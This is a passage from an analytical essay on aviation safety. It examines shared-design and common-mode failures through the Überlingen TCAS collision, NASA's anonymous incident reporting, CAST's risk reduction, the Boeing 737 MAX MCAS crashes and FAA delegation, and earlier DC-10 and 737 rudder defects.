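| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
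| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided near Überlingen at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

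A simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had put the controller first, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the point where the Tupolev crossed its path. Putting TCAS first is still the better general rule, because TCAS intervenes only after normal separation has failed, and it coordinates both aircraft. The Zurich controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew.

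Pilots had no clear common rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. One ICAO document warned pilots against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS, but the warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures said that TCAS was meant to assist pilots and left them free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but it also named controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller took priority. FAA guidance told pilots to respond to TCAS immediately, and the Boeing's operator based its training on that guidance.

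The Boeing's pilots had rehearsed TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course and an examination, but their simulators did not have TCAS. The BFU thinks the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The BFU listed the unclear and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause, along with the staffing in Zurich. In October 2002 it asked ICAO to require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller says, and ICAO's procedures now require this. Überlingen is good evidence that some practices need to be identical everywhere. An airline can teach its own version of CRM without endangering other airlines' crews, but it can't safely have its own rule about which way to turn or climb when another aircraft is approaching.

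### The flaw in every copy

TCAS might still have prevented the collision by reversing its instructions. If one crew disobeys, the system can tell the obedient crew to climb instead of descend. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, did this only if several conditions were met. One was that the aircraft that would now climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals that would make pilots distrust the system. But the Tupolev and the Boeing descended together, less than 100 feet apart vertically, so TCAS never reversed its instructions.

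Engineers identified this weakness in 2000, two years before the crash, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). In January 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) gives an estimate from mid-2002 that an aircraft in European airspace would receive a late reversal about once in 210,000 flight hours because another aircraft was manoeuvring against its own TCAS instruction.

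Engineers had also developed a correction, CP112, before the Überlingen accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with CP112 installed, TCAS reversed its instructions, and the aircraft passed safely as long as the Boeing crew obeyed.

BFU reported this result but did not list the reversal logic among the causes, and found that both units had worked as designed. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, calls the logic a contributory factor at both Yaizu and Überlingen. Both can be right, because equipment can work as specified when the specification is wrong. The flaw removed a defence that could still have saved the aircraft after they were on a collision course and the Tupolev crew had disobeyed TCAS, but it did not cause either of those errors.

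This was a common-mode failure, not just a flaw repeated across a fleet, because the two units were supposed to protect the same people. Buying from different manufacturers would not have helped, since they all built the same decision logic, developed by the research organization MITRE. Some shared logic is unavoidable, because two units must agree on which aircraft climbs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) says that the reversal logic rested on assumptions and engineering judgement that operational experience later called into question.

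Engineers improved the correction, CP112, in 2004, and standards bodies approved the new version, CP112E, as part of TCAS version 7.1 in 2008. The new logic checks whether each aircraft is following its instruction and, if one is not, reverses the instruction to the other. European law required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015, fifteen years after engineers had identified the problem.

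FlightGlobal reported that researchers had found eight other cases of the reversal problem in Europe over five years. EUROCONTROL first estimated that the reversal flaw, together with a second flaw that led pilots to misinterpret instructions to adjust their vertical speed, would cause a collision about once every three years. With newer data, it revised the estimate to once every seven and a half years, still about ten times the tolerable rate.

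No such collision happened in Europe between Überlingen and the 2015 deadline. If the revised estimate was right for the whole period, the chance of this was about one in six, so the record is compatible with that estimate. At the first estimate of one collision every three years, the chance would have been about 1 per cent, so that estimate was probably too high for the period as a whole, perhaps because more pilots were obeying TCAS after Überlingen. The weakness mattered mainly when a pilot did not follow TCAS, so a common practice of following it could reduce the danger from a flaw in a common design years before engineers had replaced the software.

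### Reporting mistakes to someone who cannot punish them

Six weeks before the 1974 TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. The FAA pays for it, but NASA holds the reports and has no power to punish anyone. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can submit reports.

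NASA's analysts read each report and may call the reporter for details. They then return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a dated receipt and remove identifying details from the rest. NASA can't order anyone to make a change, but if a report describes something urgent, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. NASA also publishes a searchable database of the anonymous reports and a monthly newsletter.

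FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. When the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days, the violation was unintentional and did not reveal a lack of competence, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

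Proposals for AI incident reporting often cite this design, which is good at showing that a problem exists but not at showing how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports depends partly on how willing pilots are to submit them, and the waiver gives them more reason to report errors that the FAA might discover anyway. There is also no good estimate of how many accidents the scheme has prevented, because all US airlines have had access to it since it began.

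### How an industry team chooses what to fix

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, unions and other organizations. They formed it in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people in thirty months. A White House commission had set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years.

A 2007 article in AeroSafety World, by an FAA analyst who took part, describes how CAST works. For each major type of accident, one group studies detailed investigation reports, sets out the sequence of events and proposes a remedy for each problem. The group on flight into terrain used ten accident reports and proposed 106 remedies. A second group then considers whether each remedy is technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, among other things. CAST adopts the best as projects,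 with a named organization responsible for each action. Membership is voluntary, but members are expected to support what they have agreed to, and nobody may pass on another member's sensitive data without permission.

A permanent analysis team decides which projects come first. It scores every past accident for severity and estimates how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. It then tracks the members' progress on each project. By October 2007, CAST had adopted 65 projects and completed 40.

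The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's (CAST) main measure is fatality risk, which it counts in "full planeload equivalents", much as IATA does. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents at US airlines with a total fatality risk of 13.9, or about 0.6 a year.

### Did the risk fall by 83 per cent?

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. It attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

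The figure must rest on averages over longer periods, because no passenger died in a US airliner crash in either of those two years. The result therefore depends on which years the averages include. CAST's original baseline was 1987–1996, which contains most of the cluster of crashes that led to its creation, so some improvement was likely even if nobody had done anything. The end date also helped, because it excluded the February 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, which killed everyone on board and added more to the total than an average year.

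The general trend would also have produced part of the fall. The worldwide death rate was halving about every ten years, so if US airlines had only matched that trend, their risk would have dropped by about 50 per cent. A fall of 83 per cent leaves 17 per cent of the original risk, about a third of what the trend would have left. Both CAST and the terrain-warning rule could have contributed to the difference, and American accident investigators had proposed that rule in 1996, before CAST existed.

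An earlier figure of 73 per cent, in the 2007 article, is the analysis team's own estimate of how much risk the projects had removed, calculated by applying them to accidents from 1987 to 2000. Members had designed many of the projects after studying accidents from those same years. A remedy tends to look effective against the accidents it was based on, so this figure doesn't independently confirm the 83 per cent.

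Later experience is better evidence that the improvement was real. After the Colgan crash, no accident to a US passenger airliner killed more than one person until the collision near Washington in January 2025. That period is too long to be explained by a lucky choice of end date. It supports the claim that flying in the United States became much safer, but not any particular estimate of CAST's share of the improvement.

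### Whether airlines learn from one another

In a 2002 study, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan examined how US airlines learned from accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. After controlling for other influences, they found that an airline's accident rate improved more when its earlier problems had varied causes. They attribute this to a deeper search for explanations than simply blaming the pilot. The effect appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Airlines with broader operations learned more from other airlines' experience and from general advances in technology.

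Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley extended this research to near misses in a 2016 study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Like Rose, they compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger.

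An airline's improvement after its own accident is weak evidence of learning, because its record would probably have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. Improvement after other airlines' accidents doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to separate from the effects of new rules and equipment that reached every airline in the same years. These studies support sharing accident data, but they don't show that any particular reporting scheme works.

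The finding about near misses suggests that airlines also need people who look for dangers that crews do not notice, such as the TCAS flaw. EUROCONTROL's 2010 review found two cases of the main reversal problem in recordings covering 3.4 million flight hours. An airline flying 300,000 hours a year could expect to record one case about every six years, and might well attribute it to a pilot who had not followed instructions.

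## Investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident rates are slow to show that a new design is dangerous, so most of the evidence about the Boeing 737 MAX comes from inquiries into how Boeing designed it, how the FAA approved it and how two crews lost control of it. Investigators can trace one mistake through years of documents, which no statistical study can do. But they already know about the crashes, and a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many that engineers were dealing with at the time.

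### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of the 737, the NG, and they sit further forward on the wing. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines tend to push the nose up further. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. FAA rules specify how the controls must feel as an aircraft approaches a stall, and Boeing found early on that the MAX might not meet these rules in tight turns at high speed.

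Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack rose too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. No display showed the pilots when MCAS was active.

The first version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if one sensor measured a high angle of attack and another measured the g-force of a tight turn. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

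In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved an extension of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing stopped requiring an unusual g-force for MCAS to activate, because a slow aircraft can approach a stall without one. Control surfaces also have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer to 2.5 degrees, four times the previous limit. After these changes, MCAS needed only one sensor reading to move the stabilizer that far.

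Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after this change, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### How one sensor could trigger it again and again

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor read 20 degrees too high during a normal climb, MCAS turned the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second for about nine seconds once the pilots retracted the flaps. The pilot could stop it and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. But if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

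A pilot who fully reverses every movement MCAS makes can keep the aircraft level as long as he can concentrate. If he reverses slightly less than MCAS added each time, the nose-down force builds until he can no longer hold the nose up with the column. The same false reading sets off a stall warning that shakes the column, and makes the instruments show different speeds and altitudes.

Pilots can disable MCAS with two cutout switches that remove electrical power from the stabilizer. They must then move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster or the stabilizer moves further out of position. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation as separate safety issues.

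Few pilots outside Boeing had heard of MCAS. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Pilots who already flew the NG could qualify on the MAX with a computer course that the FAA expected would last about two hours.

An alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. The House committee found that Boeing issued a problem report about the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the first crash.

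### Two crashes, and a flight that survived

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar, on Bali, to Jakarta with a replacement sensor on its left side. A repair company in Florida had rebuilt the sensor, and it read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. The pilots controlled the stabilizer by hand for most of the flight and landed safely.

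The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabilizer's movements or the use of the switches. The fault was still there the next morning, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. The new crew did not know how the previous crew had saved the aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, who did not reverse the movements as fully. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

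Ethiopian Airlines had a much better reputation than Lion Air, which the European Union had banned from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They appear to have restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

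### How high was the crash rate?

Airlines had 387 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded them. Published estimates put their completed flights at about 500,000 to 650,000, so the two fatal crashes amount to three or four per million flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a recent worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. By this comparison, the MAX had fatal crashes about ten times as often as the average airliner.

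Two crashes are too few to estimate a precise rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 14 crashes per million flights, and the lower end is close to the worldwide average. If the MAX had been as safe as the average airliner, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights would have been between 1 and 3 per cent. Across many aircraft types and many years, such a record would occasionally occur by chance. The stronger evidence against the MAX was that both aircraft crashed in the same unusual way.

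### How the MAX passed the FAA's rules

Boeing certified the MAX by amending the 737's existing type certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must assess the parts it has changed and any others those changes affect. The remaining parts can keep their earlier approvals, some of which, for the MAX, dated from 1967.

The MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensors as the NG, and the design changes did not affect how they worked, so the certification rule did not require a new assessment of them. But a faulty sensor, which could produce false warnings on the NG, could also cause the stabilizer to move on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and recommended extending it to parts that could affect a change, which would have included the sensors.

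The rules on system failures would normally prevent a single faulty sensor from causing a crash. Engineers classify each failure by its worst effect, from minor to catastrophic. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous" at worst, one step below catastrophic, so the rules allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

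That classification depended on how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights usually allows one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer by just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times for airline pilots. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer to deal with abnormal events, even ones they were expecting.

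In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. Under the later limit of 2.5 degrees, MCAS could complete a full movement of the stabilizer in ten seconds. The House committee found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or their pilots. Boeing said the rules did not require it to submit those documents.

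Boeing's probability calculation was also generous. Hazardous failures must occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing assumed only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly), which allowed the system's own failure rate to be as high as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard way to show compliance. Both crashes followed ordinary takeoffs, and the thousandfold allowance did not reflect that danger.

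### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization, under which some of its employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA at first let the unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the project continued. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

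Regulators can delegate routine checks without much risk, so the number of delegated documents is a poor measure of lost independence. On the 737 MAX, however, the FAA gave up direct review of MCAS, a new function whose details it did not know. Boeing's submissions described MCAS in fragments, and Boeing had not updated some of them to show its use at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which is a reasonable judgement, though made in hindsight.

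Some of the people acting for the FAA noticed problems. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a Boeing employee with FAA authority raised another concern about faulty sensor data. Colleagues discounted it, and the FAA never heard about it. Boeing's procedures called for such employees to try to resolve issues inside the company before involving FAA engineers. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. The House committee acknowledges that not every such omission broke FAA rules.

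In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted as the FAA's representatives, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey took place during the busiest part of the MAX's certification. It shows that many of these employees did not feel free to act independently, but not how often they approved something they thought unsafe. Moving their work to the FAA would not necessarily have removed the pressure. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

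The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in June 2020 and a fuller review in February 2021. The inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate, so the FAA focused on features it considered riskier, such as the new engines. Some FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who set training requirements said they did not. Poor communication within the FAA therefore compounded Boeing's omissions.

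### The months between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling unwanted stabilizer movement to the flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS, although an earlier draft had. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

In December, FAA staff estimated that without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The House committee describes this decision as gambling with the public's safety.

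The estimate was less alarming in the short term than it sounds. If airlines eventually flew 5,000 MAX aircraft for 30 years each, for example, fifteen crashes would be one for every 10,000 aircraft-years of service. Between the two crashes, airlines had about 300 MAX aircraft on average, which accumulated a little over 100 aircraft-years. On those assumptions, the chance of another crash before 10 March was about 1 per cent.

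A second crash so soon suggests that the risk estimate was too low. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said at a hearing that the estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. Boeing had relied on pilots responding quickly when it classified the hazard, and the FAA did the same in its November order. The risk estimate was therefore not an independent check on the assumption that had led to the flawed design.

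Boeing still wanted to limit training, and in January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS from printed material alone. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

### Why foreign approval added so little

Foreign regulators reviewing an FAA-approved aircraft concentrate on features that are new or that their own rules treat differently. These reviews are most useful when the FAA has correctly identified the new features.

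In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the 737's speed trim system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training. This description gave both the FAA and foreign regulators less reason to examine MCAS. The European and Canadian authorities reviewed how Boeing had managed the aircraft's development. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even FAA specialists could not have learned from the documents submitted for certification which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. A foreign regulator working from the same documents would have lacked the same information. Brazil's regulator reportedly required pilots to learn about MCAS, so an independent review was possible, but the regulator did not discover the danger of a single sensor failure.

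After the second crash, foreign regulators acted before the FAA did.

| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before there was proof that the two accidents had the same cause. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day, a few hours after Canada did, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two flights. Waiting for evidence can prevent needless groundings, but two crashes of a new aircraft type within five months were already a reason for caution. The other regulators could act on their own because the crashes were public, whereas during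 certification they had depended on what Boeing and the FAA told them.

European officials relied less on the FAA in the review that followed. They ran their own flight tests and examined the flight controls as a whole, not just MCAS. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings of the technical review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators.

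All the regulators accepted the same basic correction. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabilizer so far that a pilot can't hold the nose up with the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. Canada and the European Union added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning, and Boeing committed to the Europeans that it would develop another source of angle-of-attack data. The extra reviews delayed the aircraft's return, and China's airlines did not resume flying passengers on it until January 2023.

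### What the inquiries say about crews and mechanics

Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of design, training and maintenance (Euronews, 2019). They listed nine contributing factors, including the assumptions about pilot response, the miscalibrated sensor and the incomplete log entry. Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* quotes the chief investigator as saying that the crash might not have happened if one of the nine had been absent. According to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the investigators also thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after its earlier faults, and found 31 pages missing from the October maintenance logs.

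The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reaches a narrower conclusion, that the probable cause was MCAS's repeated response to a false sensor reading. American and French investigators who had taken part in the inquiry then published separate comments, a step Flightradar24 calls highly unusual.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but thought the report paid too little attention to how the crew had responded. For example, the pilots had left the engines at takeoff power, which made the hand wheel harder to turn. The NTSB (2022) published its comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed several findings, including the Ethiopian bureau's conclusion that an electrical fault had caused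 the sensor to fail. The NTSB thought a bird had probably struck it.

Each side had some reason to favour its own account. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country where Boeing built the aircraft. But in September 2019, the NTSB had criticized Boeing's assumptions about pilots and asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider the effect of several simultaneous alarms.

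Differences between crews help to explain why the Denpasar flight landed and the next one crashed, although the surviving crew had a third pilot who was free to watch. They do little to explain why MCAS endangered all three flights. The captains of the two flights that crashed each had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Boeing also sold the MAX to airlines worldwide, so its design had to be safe with ordinary crews and imperfect maintenance. Sensors on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes fail, whatever the cause, so the dispute over whether a bird hit one matters less than it might seem.

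### Three readings of the case

Critics of standardization see the MAX as a case of one mistake spreading through a shared design and a shared certifier, and the evidence for this is strong. Two airlines with different safety records suffered the same kind of crash, although their sensors probably failed for different reasons, and neither airline's other safeguards made up for the flaw. Boeing's engineers, its employees acting for the FAA, the FAA itself and foreign regulators were supposed to check the design in turn. Their assessments had a common-mode failure because they all relied on similar assumptions about pilots and incomplete descriptions of MCAS. MCAS itself had a single point of failure, since it used one sensor with no backup.

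The shared design explains how widely the mistake spread better than it explains why the mistake was made. A manufacturer that sold aircraft to a single airline could still have connected MCAS to only one sensor.

Defenders of standards reply that Boeing evaded them. It delivered aircraft whose sensor alert did not work, although the approved design included that alert. MCAS violated Boeing's own requirement that it not interfere with dive recovery. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

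Evasion was only part of the explanation, so enforcing the existing rules would not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for approving the MAX as a derivative, and those rules did not require anyone to look again at the sensors. The assumed four-second pilot response time came from official guidance, and a wrong number in a standard affects every manufacturer that follows it. The case therefore supports better standards as well as stricter enforcement.

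A third reading is that Boeing concealed MCAS because it wanted the MAX to count as nearly the same aircraft as the NG. Airlines save money if their pilots can fly both without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training, so a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing's managers made avoiding that requirement a design objective. In 2013, they rejected an additional airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing's chief technical pilot later talked at least one foreign airline out of simulator training, and boasted in a message about how much money he was saving Boeing.

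The wish to avoid training best explains the concealment, because the 2013 plan for describing MCAS states that motive explicitly. However, the House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the 2016 redesign with the request to remove MCAS from the manual. The wish to avoid training also doesn't explain why MCAS used one sensor when the aircraft already had two, although comparing the two might have required a new alert and more training.

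The three readings are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Independent reviewers would help against shared assumptions if they could see the original design data, and penalties would help against evasion. Commonality needs a different remedy because it benefits pilots who move between aircraft. Staying below the threshold in the FAA's training decision was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Boeing, so the company had a strong incentive to make a new function look like an old one. A regulator that applies less scrutiny to similar designs therefore has to check for itself that they are similar.

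### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its conditions. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command, and face penalties if they conceal it. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees or stop them from contacting the agency. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a new critical design feature before delegating findings about that feature.

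The law also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 lacks one, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. When two more MAX models were about to miss the deadline in 2022, Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if the whole family had the same cockpit. Congress exempted the two models on condition that MAX aircraft received other safety improvements. This was another exception made for the sake of commonality, though this time Congress debated it openly.

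The act also created a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. It also found that employees did not always understand or trust the company's safety procedures.

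A few weeks earlier, on 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its workers, and said ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

The missing bolts were a production error, not a flaw in the approved design, so they provide little evidence about the delegation of design approval. But they show the limits of taking delegated work back. Since 2019, the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, but its inspectors did not find that the bolts were missing. The agency responded by capping production at 38 MAX aircraft a month and putting more inspectors in the factories.

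In 2025, the FAA began to return some authority to Boeing. It renewed the company's delegation for three years from June. In September, it proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations. In one case, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. In October, it raised the cap on MAX production to 42 a month.

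Because Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks, the FAA could measure the effect of delegation by recording the defects that airlines later find in each aircraft and comparing the two groups. The comparison would be fairest if factory workers did not know in advance who would certify each aircraft, but a fixed weekly schedule makes this difficult to conceal.

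## Other accidents and groundings traced to something shared

Investigators have traced accidents to shared designs, parts, software and working practices since at least the 1970s. In most of the cases below, someone had seen signs of the problem before the accident. The cases differ in how many aircraft had the flaw, how long it took to fix and what kept the harm from spreading.

### The DC-10's cargo door

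On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the cables that ran to the tail. The captain kept enough control to land at Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived.

The door opened outwards, so only its latches held it shut against the cabin pressure. A baggage handler had forced the outside handle closed even though the latches had not fully engaged. The NTSB recommended changing the lock so that the handle could not close unless the latches had engaged, and adding vents so that escaping air would not break the floor. The FAA could have ordered changes through an airworthiness directive, but its administrator agreed that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, would issue service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow.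 Two weeks after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote in an internal memorandum that he expected more doors to come open, usually destroying the aircraft.

On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Workers had not fitted a new support plate to the door before delivery, although the manufacturer's records listed the work as done.

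The DC-10's duplicated controls ran under the same floor, so one collapse could disable them together. More than 100 aircraft had this weakness. At Windsor, the aircraft was carrying few passengers and the floor gave way only partly, which left the captain some control. The FAA made the door changes compulsory within days of the Paris crash, nearly 21 months after the Windsor accident. In 1975, it ordered stronger floors or better venting on wide-body aircraft from several manufacturers, including designs that had never had such an accident.

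### The 737's rudder valve

On 3 March 1991, a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The NTSB closed its first investigation without finding the cause. On 8 September 1994, a USAir 737 crashed in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 on board.

Investigators came to suspect a valve in the unit that moves the rudder. It contained two slides, one inside the other, so that if one jammed, the other could still control the rudder. In 1992, a United pilot checking his controls on the ground had felt a rudder pedal stick, and tests on that aircraft's valve showed that it could sometimes move the rudder the wrong way. Early in 1994, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a modified valve, but gave them five years to do it.

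Investigators found no physical proof in either wreck that the valve had jammed. They learned more from an Eastwind Airlines 737 whose rudder moved unexpectedly in June 1996, because its crew survived to describe what happened. The investigators also pumped hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold valve. The outer slide jammed, and the inner slide then travelled too far and reversed the rudder. In 1999, the NTSB concluded that such a reversal had most likely caused the USAir crash, and it later reached the same conclusion about the United crash. Boeing argued that the evidence did not rule out an error by the USAir pilots.

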